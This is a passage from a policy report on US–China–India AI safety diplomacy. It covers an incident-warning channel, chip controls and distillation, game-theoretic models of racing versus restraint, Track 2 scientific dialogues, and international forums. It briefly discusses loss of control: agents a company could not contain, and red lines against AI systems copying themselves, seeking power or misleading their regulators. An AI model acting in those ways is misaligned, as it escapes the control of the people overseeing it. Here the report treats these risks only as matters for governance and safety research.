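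5. **Confirmation.** Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that this was an accident. Suppose it initially puts the chance of a deliberate American attack at 50 per cent. A bare denial tells it almost nothing, because a guilty government would send one too. A message that lets the hospital shut out the remaining agents is better evidence. If an innocent government would send such a message 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 20 per cent, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to

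 (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20 per cent.

 The hospital could then check whether the attack had stopped when the Americans said it had. *Undecided: how to acknowledge a message, and what evidence to send with it.*

6. **Protection of secrets.** The hospital's engineers need to know how the agents got in. If they used a flaw that nobody has repaired, telling Beijing could also give Chinese hackers a way into American hospitals. Washington could send the addresses at once and report the flaw to the software's maker, which can repair it for everyone. In return, Beijing would have to keep the laboratory's confidential information to itself. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. *Undecided: who may see a message, and whether the receiver may publish it or use it as grounds for sanctions.*

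Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The Chengdu case is an accident, but nobody there could know that at first. Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. For a hospital, lower-level officials could handle most of the response, so the presidents would not have to defend their countries' reputations while the scanners are still off.

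Indian institutions, such as a hospital in Mumbai, would have no place in a channel between the United States and China, which is one reason Indian officials want to take part in any consultation.

### Chip controls and distillation

The Chinese delegation's main complaint in Geneva was about American chip controls, which the United States has since tightened. The latest rule, on data centres abroad, came on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures on 17 November. The Treasury and the State Department helped to draft the rule, and their heads sat beside Trump at the meeting.

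Beijing can retaliate strongly because American industry depends on Chinese rare earths and other minerals. The Straits Times quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks China should hold back and work with the friendlier members of Trump's team, since new controls on rare earths would wreck the trade truce.

Yet Xi's published remarks on AI safety in Shenzhen didn't mention chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries complained about the rule separately. This is an improvement on Geneva, where the chip dispute took over the meeting. An AI dialogue can survive a chip dispute if both sides keep the two subjects separate, but that will be difficult when the same trade officials handle both.

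American policy is also hard to predict. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Bessent says Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, and Chinese companies have ordered few. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, though he recognised that China would then make its own.

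Allegations about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and another supporter of sales to China, have made the subject more sensitive. According to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026), he resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman suspected of spying for Beijing, and the board reappointed him on 23 November. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusation groundless.

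The United States has complained about distillation, much as China has about chips. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House's science office accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. The office called for government agencies and AI companies to work together more closely against the practice, according to Fudan University. It also warned that copying strips away a model's safety protections, but it didn't accuse the Chinese government of approving the campaigns.

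If the accusation is right, American companies have good reason to hide how their models work, even from a partner in safety testing. But the accusation also partly undermines the fear that China would race ahead during an American pause. Distillation could bring Chinese models closer to the paused American ones, but it would help much less in surpassing them.

### Why each side suspects a trap

Some people in Beijing suspect that America wants to freeze the AI race while it is ahead. American officials suspect that China exaggerates its weakness to win concessions. The Los Angeles Times compares this with China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cyber negotiations with the Obama administration. Many in Washington now think that both agreements put American companies at a disadvantage.

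The two sides also disagree about what the race is. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says American companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He says China sees several races and concentrates on using AI in factories, robots and other products. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says many Americans find this hard to believe and wonder whether China has an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

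The evidence for a hidden programme is weak. According to the newspaper, most insiders think Beijing's instructions to companies reflect its real priorities. Sheehan points out that Chinese companies also have far less money than American ones. In May OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while the leading listed Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each. Remler's explanation is less flattering than Kennedy's. He thinks China fell behind because it lacked computing power, and that it would compete at the frontier if it could. Both explanations may be right about the present, but they imply different things about what China would do with more chips.

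Trump has ruled out some forms of agreement. On 19 November, the day he met Xi, he told Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He promised joint guardrails a day later, which is consistent with this only if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to rules agreed between two. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, so any guardrails would probably leave American companies free to develop models as fast as they like.

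Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives neither country much reason to stop. He still sees value in talks that help the governments understand the risks.

### When restraint pays

A simple game shows how much the two countries would have to trust each other before restraint made sense. Each chooses to restrain its most dangerous AI work or to race. *The payoffs are invented. A higher number is better for the country making the choice.*

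| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other country restrains. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing has one of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint pays if

4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, so *p* ≥ 2/3.

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each will race if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to keep its word. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare.

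Safeguards can reduce how much a country needs to trust the other before restraining itself. For instance, it might be able to detect the other's training run early and resume its own before falling far behind. If that raises the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, the expected payoff of restraint is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Restraint is then at least as good as the alternative if 3*p* + 1 ≥ *p* + 2, so *p* only has to reach 1/2.

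If the payoff for racing alone is 5, however, no level of trust is enough without the safeguards. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, and restraint would need *p* ≥ 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Raising the payoff for restraining alone to 1 doesn't help, because restraint is then worth 3*p* + 1, which is always less than 3*p* + 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

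The policymakers whom Mehta describes believe in the second game. They expect the first country with AGI to use it to build even better AI and so leave everyone else behind permanently. The Chinese executives who say they may never catch up give this view some support, but the past few years give it less, since Chinese models have stayed within roughly four to nine months of American ones. That record is not evidence of what would happen if AI systems began to improve themselves without much human help.

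People who want a joint slowdown think the first game applies, because a country that wins the race could still lose control of the AI it built. The attack on Hugging Face supports their view, since one of the world's leading companies couldn't contain its own agents and took a week to identify them. But the attack was limited, and both governments may expect better security to solve the problem.

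Much of the disagreement is therefore about the risk of an accident. Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 5 without a catastrophe and 0 with one. A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe lowers the expected payoff to 4.5, which is still above the 4 from mutual restraint. At 20 per cent the two are equal, and at 40 per cent racing alone is worth 3, as in the first game. Better evidence about loss of control could change a government's choice even if its opinion of the other government stayed the same.

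Chinese officials who suspect a trap may accept that the first game describes the situation but put *p* well below two-thirds. The new chip rule and Trump's refusal to slow down give them reasons to do so. Distillation and the memory of earlier agreements give American officials reasons to set *p* low too. Reliable verification would help in either game, because a country that expects to be caught early can't expect to race alone for long.

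The game treats each country as a single player that chooses once. In reality, American companies also race one another, and the two presidents may meet four times in one year. Repeated meetings let the governments start with promises that are easy to keep and see how those turn out.

The incident channel is a promise of that kind, because neither country has to slow down to use it. If the sender gains 9 when the other side handles a warning responsibly and loses 1 when the other side ignores or exploits it, the warning is worth sending whenever 9*p* ≥ 1 − *p*, or *p* ≥ 10 per cent, where *p* is the probability that the other side handles it responsibly. Two governments that are far from trusting each other enough to pause could therefore still have good reason to use the channel.

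## Running unofficial dialogues between scientists and former officials

Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks are mainly useful for letting private people try out a text on something governments can't yet agree on. A private funder can pay for these talks directly. Americans and Chinese have held them on AI since 2019. The talks have produced some good texts, but it is hard to show that any government acted because of one.

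### How unofficial talks work

Usually a think tank or university on each side convenes the talks and chooses its own delegation, and a foundation pays, so neither government can end the talks by cutting a budget. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have met in neutral countries with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

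Most of the discussion is confidential. Under the Chatham House rule, participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A retired general can then admit a weakness in his country's position without being named in the press.

Participants pass the results of a dialogue on to officials they know, or publish them. A joint statement commits everyone who signs it to every sentence, while a chair's summary commits only the chair. Delegations can also write parallel papers, each setting out its own views. In Track 1.5 talks, which include serving officials, those officials hear the arguments directly, but their presence can make the other participants more careful about what they say.

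### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series for scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its founders are Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings and takes no money from AI companies, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, though some of those companies' employees sign the dialogues' statements.

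| Meeting | Signatories besides the founders | What the text asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and others | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, the heads of Z.ai and BAAI | Five red lines |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson, staff of Anthropic and Z.ai | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
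| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Fu, Xue, two members of CAICT's staff | Compulsory evaluations, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Other AI researchers and governance specialists | Joint work against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says that no AI system should:

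- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

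The signatories also wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and they wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The red lines are easy to remember but hard to apply, because nobody has defined an "undue" increase in power or a "serious" loss. British testers found that Kimi K3 can attack small company networks. That ability is close to the red line on cyberattacks and may cross it, but the statement did not require anyone to respond.

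The London text is more practical. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in English and Chinese. The signatories ask governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber skill at which a model would have to be tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. They want a legal compact to set out these rules because they think voluntary promises are not enough. Developers would also give vetted defenders early access to a model so that they could repair weaknesses before others found them. The signatories predict that non-state attackers with few resources will gain some state-level cyber abilities by April 2027.

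### Think-tank dialogues, and India's absence

The Brookings–Tsinghua series focuses on AI and national security. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led it from October 2019, according to the South China Morning Post. The series had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's count in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two teams have stayed much the same and met online during the pandemic.

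Early on, the teams found that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, according to Brookings (2025). In August 2024 they published a glossary giving the American and Chinese definitions side by side. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions showed where the two sides perceived risks differently. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions "progressed haltingly" between 2019 and 2024.

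Other dialogues cover narrower or related subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held their eighth round of talks on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. The talks were off the record but ended in an agreed text, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In December 2025, experts from both countries met for a day in Vienna to discuss AI and nuclear energy. The organisers published only a chair's summary, GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

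No comparable series with a regular Indian delegation seems to exist. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, which covers the meetings up to 2025, lists no signatories from Indian institutions. Indians do attend larger events, but these seldom keep the same people working on one problem for years. AI Safety Connect held a large event in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), and India's High Commissioner in London spoke at the meeting described in The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*.

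Organisers of AI dialogues have probably left Indians out because they invited only the countries that build the most advanced models. Inexperience can't be the reason, since retired Indian officials have held unofficial talks with Pakistanis for decades. The cheapest remedy is to invite two or three Indians to an existing series for its sessions on open-weight models, which Indian companies host.

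### Whether dialogues have influenced governments

Good evidence that a dialogue influenced a government would be an official crediting the dialogue, a government document using its wording, or an idea that no official had considered before the dialogue. It isn't enough that a government later did what the dialogue recommended.

The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a policy influenced by unofficial dialogue. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on the importance of such control among its dialogue's achievements. But the Pentagon had already committed to this principle in its 2022 nuclear review, when Colin Kahl, who now takes part in the dialogue, was its policy chief. On the American side, the idea may therefore have passed from the government to the dialogue. The dialogue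 could still have helped to persuade Beijing, but no Chinese official seems to have said so publicly.

Participants also claim to have prepared the Geneva talks of May 2024, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) agree in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. In an April 2024 thread reposted by Afternoon Tea For You (2024), Ryan Hass of Brookings wrote that he and Kahl had summarised areas of consensus to help officials plan. But Biden and Xi had already approved official talks by then.

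The case that unofficial dialogues influenced the incident channel is weaker. In June 2026 a report from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP 2026) recommended high-level communication about AI incidents, but officials had been discussing a channel since before May.

Around the time of the May summit, Bessent said that official talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The London scientists had chosen the same subject a month earlier, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* grew out of Kahl's remarks at a recent round of dialogue with Tsinghua. Alarm over Mythos is a simpler explanation for Bessent's interest than the influence of these dialogues.

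There are stronger signs of influence inside China. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA partly to its founders' participation in international discussions, and Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu had signed the Beijing red lines a year before CnAISDA began. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Venice statement ten months before the laboratory published its own risk framework. Four months after the London meeting recommended delaying the release of model weights, Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed in Beijing, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.ai may have just copied American companies that were already restricting their models. Even so, participants who run laboratories can act on a statement without having to persuade a government.

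### Pugwash and arms control

The Beijing statement claims that scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The usual example is the Pugwash Conferences. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and 22 of them met two years later in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped found them.

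Pugwash's influence is easier to trace than that of the AI dialogues so far. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so it didn't need the stations.

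The effect of unofficial dialogue on missile defence policy is harder to judge. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, American scientists argued that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier rejected that argument in 1967, but the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty in 1972. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists helped to change Soviet policy. Sceptics can point instead to the defences' cost and poor performance, and to the Americans' plans to build their own system, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to bargain.

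Historians also disagree about what led to the test ban. Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to public protest against radioactive fallout. Some of the early claims about Pugwash's influence came from participants, including Rotblat, who wrote a history of it. We can fairly conclude that Pugwash gave governments workable ideas and people who understood them, but not that it caused the treaties.

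Evangelista argues that outsiders found it hard to reach Soviet leaders, but a leader who was persuaded could change policy quickly. Scientists could reach officials more easily in Washington, but then had to win over Congress and rival agencies. If China resembles the Soviet Union, a participant with access to the leadership may matter more than several well-known professors without it.

### How to run a dialogue

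*The group size and deadlines below are suggestions.* Suppose a foundation wants American and Chinese specialists to decide how long a developer should wait before publishing the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws.

1. Choose people who can reach whoever decides. Each candidate should be able to name an official or executive who would read the result, and say when they last spoke. Each side needs someone who manages model releases, an engineer who repairs widely used software, and a former official who still advises a ministry. Eight people a side is plenty.

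2. Fix a question that one page can answer. "How can we make open models safe?" invites three days of speeches. Asking about the length of a delay should produce a number of days and a list of exceptions. It also bears on open-source security, which former American negotiators in Kimmel's poll considered feasible. Participants should settle beforehand what they won't discuss. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* notes that governments may want to keep their offensive AI abilities secret.

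3. Exchange short papers in both languages a month ahead. Each paper should define its main terms and say what evidence would change its authors' minds. Otherwise the delegations may spend the first morning discovering that "release" means a public chatbot to one side and downloadable weights to the other.

4. Agree on the text in both languages at the meeting. The London statement shows why. In English it says that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. One bilingual participant from each side should compare the versions line by line before anyone signs. The text should also record what remains in dispute.

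5. Brief both governments within two weeks, using the same text. The scientists met senior Chinese officials after drafting their statements in Beijing and Shanghai, but the organisers describe no matching session in Washington. A foundation should pay for both briefings from the start.

6. Go back within three to six months. The organisers should ask each official and company what they did with the text, and write down the answers. If a company changes its waiting period, they should ask who decided and why. Such a record would be better evidence of influence than most existing dialogues can offer.

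### How dialogues go wrong

The same people can end up meeting every year. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement, 21 had signed an earlier one, and seven had signed all four. In May 2026 Singapore hosted another scientific exchange. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 steering committee members, nine of whom had taken part in IDAIS. Some repetition is useful, because people speak more frankly once they know each other, but it becomes a problem when newcomers bring no new access. The new signatories in Shanghai did bring new access, since they included two people from CAICT and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. A group for younger scholars, like the one described in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), can also supply successors.

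Statements become vague when organisers want every famous guest to sign. One sign of this is that a government or company could endorse the text without changing anything it does. The Ditchley Park call for coordinated action was vague in this way. It was still a reasonable start for people who had never met as a group, but a fifth statement like it would have been a waste of money.

Some people at these dialogues can't speak freely. Many of the Chinese participants work for state institutions, and China Focus notes that Western researchers often can't tell whether a colleague is giving a personal opinion or an official message. Employees of American companies have to protect company secrets. If nobody disagrees with their own side over two days, even in small groups, the organisers are probably hearing prepared positions. In that case, a chair's summary may produce more honest discussion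 than a statement everybody has to sign.

A dialogue can also produce good work that no official reads. According to China Focus, no regular process feeds the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary into the work of the American standards institute, NIST. In a September 2026 article published by Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian of CISS wrote that experts had already discussed many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle was now political. She is right about the broad questions, but practical details, such as what an incident warning should contain, still need technical work, and officials will soon have a reason to read that work.

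### Whether the meetings serve Beijing

Critics fear that such meetings lend respectability to an authoritarian government and help it influence foreigners. The Communist Party has departments whose work includes cultivating useful people outside the Party, and a Nobel laureate who praises Chinese cooperation on safety is very useful to them. The report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described officials' attendance at the 2024 Beijing meeting as tacit endorsement. Scientists who take part can also appear to endorse the government. In 2025 scientists signed the Shanghai statement on the sidelines of WAIC, where China was promoting its proposal for a global AI organisation, as Concordia AI reported.

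Critics can also cite Xiao's article, which argued that progress in official talks required avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions beforehand. Beijing wants the same thing, and Xiao's years of meetings with Brookings make her more persuasive to foreign readers than a government spokesman would be.

The organisers reply that talking doesn't imply approval. According to *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has sustained Brookings' dialogue, because both governments see that AI could increase the risk of unintended escalation. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials also say that official AI talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Unofficial talks should do the same, though the Chinese side learns about America too.

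The organisers' best evidence that the dialogues gave the Chinese government little propaganda is the texts they produced. Neither the Beijing red lines nor the London statement criticises export controls or endorses a Chinese diplomatic initiative. The London statement's call to delay dangerous open-weight releases would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models.

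The objection applies more strongly to the events around a text, such as photographs with ministers and speeches at a state-backed conference. Organisers can avoid most of these by meeting in a third country, naming their funders, and keeping the talks separate from government celebrations. They should also insist on the right to invite some of the Chinese participants. If the host institution demands control of the whole Chinese guest list or wants official slogans in the text, the funder should be willing to cancel.

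## Using international bodies to which both countries belong

Scientists who have agreed on a text can take it to an international body that includes both China and India, without having to approach each government separately. Both countries belong to most of the forums that discuss AI, but hardly any of these forums can bind a government, and some barely discuss catastrophic risk.

| Body | Chinese and Indian membership | What it can decide | Record on severe AI risk | When to choose it |
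|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Two Chinese scientists, one Indian | The content of its own reports | Warned in July 2026 of possible catastrophic outcomes | To put evidence before every government |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to both | Nothing binding | General talk of safety | To win wide acceptance of a finished proposal |
| Summits since Bletchley | Both | Declarations, company promises | Strong in 2023 and 2024, weaker since | To get promises from companies |
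| International AI Safety Report | Both, in earlier editions | The content of its own reports | Detailed reviews of the evidence | To settle a technical dispute |
| BRICS | Both | Declarations and joint programmes, by consensus | Almost none | For practical work that doesn't need the United States |
| G20 | Both | Declarations, by consensus | General principles | To get one sentence endorsed by all three leaders |
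| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | Not yet clear | None so far | To train officials in its member countries |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Neither was a founder | Shared test methods | Joint tests of models | To compare ways of testing |

### Two scientific reports

The UN General Assembly created its 40-member scientific panel in 2025. Members serve in a personal capacity. According to Fudan University, the Chinese members are Haitao Song and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. The Indian member, Balaraman Ravindran, runs CeRAI at IIT Madras. Two members are American, although the United States voted against the panel's appointment.

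The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing its risks, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also finds that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Because the panel includes Indian and Chinese members, an official in Delhi or Beijing who wants to raise loss of control can now cite a compatriot's work instead of a Californian company's. The members broadly agreed on the report, but none had to endorse every point.

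The panel may not recommend policies, so it can report that a test misses dangerous behaviour but can't tell governments to require a better one. A funder can still help by paying for evidence the panel lacks. The Indian-language evaluation suite would be a good choice, since the panel noted that models perform unevenly across languages. The panel will publish short briefs before its first full report in 2027, so it could report a good result sooner.

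The countries at Bletchley commissioned the other report. More than 100 experts contributed to this year's edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Zeng Yi and Ravindran were among the advisers on earlier editions. The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, so it can go into more detail than the UN panel, whose seven subjects include farming and child safety.

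Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them. When the panel's report came out, he said that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). A sceptical minister might reasonably want to hear this from another panel member.

### Forums for governments

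The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. It is a forum for governments and others to discuss AI and share what they have learned, and it does not adopt rules.

According to the United Nations, the organisers asked governments and private bodies to apply to co-chair discussions on four themes, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The next session is in New York in May 2027. If the organisers repeat the invitation, a funder could help an Indian or Chinese partner apply. A co-chair has some say over which questions the ministers hear, which is probably more useful than giving a speech from the floor.

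The summit series has no fixed membership, and each host draws up its own guest list and agenda. Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley was politically difficult, but Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, thinks it was right. China, India, the United States and 25 other countries signed the declaration, along with the EU. In Seoul in May 2024, India signed the ministers' statement, but China didn't. In Paris, China and India both signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

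Anyone who wants severe risk on the agenda should therefore talk to the next host at least a year ahead. One governance expert told Transformer that the series was worth keeping simply so that governments have somewhere to meet if something goes badly wrong. That is a fair point, but governments would get more from an emergency meeting if they already had a draft text.

China, India and the United States all belong to the G20, which adopted general AI principles in 2019. The United States holds the presidency this year, and the Miami summit is unlikely to produce much on AI because Trump opposes "globalist regulation". The outlook is better for 2027, when Britain takes over, and 2028, when South Korea does, because they hosted the first two AI summits and know the subject.

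BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, met in New Delhi in September 2026. Xi Jinping proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran. This would give poorer countries cheap models but could also spread models with weak safeguards. India could ask that every model in the community come with published results from tests for dangerous abilities. This would take few resources, and China would find it awkward to refuse.

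BRICS also has cybersecurity programs that could be useful. Its leaders praised the Rapid Information Security Channel, through which financial authorities work together on cyber threats, and the group's yearly cyber exercises, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). A future exercise could simulate a swarm of AI agents attacking banks in several countries at once, and central bankers could take part without needing a view on the risk of human extinction.

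### Bodies that leave one or both out

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), 38 countries had joined by then, China was the first to ratify, and preparations for full operation were still under way.

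India has not joined China's new AI governance body. Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Pakistan are founding members, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026). Iran signed two weeks after the ceremony, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Ethiopia and Indonesia also belong, bringing the number of BRICS members to at least seven, including China. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that India stayed out because of security concerns and its other alignments, and warns that it could end up isolated.

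The warning seems exaggerated for now, because the organisation doesn't set rules, so India isn't missing a chance to shape them. It would be more convincing if the organisation began to set standards for Chinese open-weight models, because Indian companies such as Sarvam would then host models built to standards India had no say in. A funder shouldn't use the organisation for work that needs India or the United States to take part. But it may become a good way to teach testing to officials in Laos or Zambia, because Beijing has made training for developing countries a priority.

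The network of AI safety institutes launched in 2024 with founders including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Neither China nor India was a founder, and neither seems to have joined since. The network's members have jointly tested models in several languages, including Mandarin and Telugu, without either country's institute taking part.

India's main obstacle to joining the network is that it has no working institute to send, and China's is political. While these obstacles remain, the network could publish its methods and invite Shanghai AI Laboratory or an Indian university to repeat the tests on an open-weight model, which would not require a vote on admitting a new member.

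### What a broad agenda does to severe risk

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 dealt mainly with the safety of the most capable models. Two texts from 2026 came out of meetings with a much wider agenda.

| Text | What it contains on severe risk |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional"; concern about "unintended issues of control" |
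| Co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 UN Dialogue | AI holds promise "provided its opportunities are weighed against its risks" |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 | Cooperation on "mitigating potential risks" |

The BRICS declaration, as quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), lists six aims in a single sentence. Reducing risks comes last, after aims such as access, energy efficiency and economic growth. Elsewhere, the leaders named specific harms that their citizens already suffer, such as deepfakes, cybercrime and hate speech.

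The UN case is more telling because severe risk was up for discussion when the meeting began. The panel's co-chairs were to present their report on the first morning. In his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office (ODET), reports that the co-chairs of the Dialogue listed four areas of emerging agreement in their summary of the two-day meeting. They mentioned harm to children, unequal computing power and human rights, but not catastrophe or loss of control.

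Delegates may still have discussed the subject. The co-chairs were recording what many countries agreed on, so they would have left out a danger that worries only some of them. But the same will probably happen at any meeting where 163 delegations each bring their own priorities.

The Bletchley Declaration's specific wording didn't oblige anyone to hold back a model, but its signatories commissioned the Safety Report, and at the next summit companies promised to run tests. Nobody could build a work programme on a phrase as vague as "potential risks". A funder's partners should therefore ask a broad forum for a separate working group or annex on severe risk, because negotiators are likely to cut any mention of specific risks from the final draft of the main declaration.

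### India and China

Indian and Chinese officials bring a difficult history even to forums to which both countries belong. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, on the disputed Himalayan border. Twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died. India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps and tightened its checks on Chinese investment. Direct flights between the two countries stopped during the pandemic and didn't resume for more than five years.

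Relations began to improve in October 2024, when the two governments agreed on patrols along the last contested stretches of the front line and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, held formal talks with Xi. Modi visited China in August 2025, and flights resumed that autumn. The border dispute remains unsettled, and China is still close to Pakistan.

There seems to be no public record of bilateral talks between India and China on AI risk. They have only endorsed the same statements in larger groups, such as those at Bletchley and in BRICS. The United States has a dialogue with China and works with India on supply chains, so the relationship between India and China is the weakest of the three.

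A three-sided project depends on all three relationships. *The following figure is invented.* Suppose that each pair of countries has an 80 per cent chance of getting through a year without a quarrel that stops joint work. If quarrels are independent of one another, the chance that all three pairs manage it is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent.

Organisers can improve on this by making sure no team has to deal directly with another. An institute in Singapore or Geneva could send the same test to groups in all three countries, collect the results and publish whatever arrives. If a border clash made the Indian team withdraw, the other two could finish. The institute should also host any meetings, so that nobody needs a visa from a rival. It should leave out anything about power grids or military networks.

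### A small group or a universal forum

Lucia Velasco, who helped propose separate tracks for safety and public benefits, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense to discuss a new model's rogue behaviour in a particular facility with every country. A government that had to share such details with 192 others would probably share nothing.

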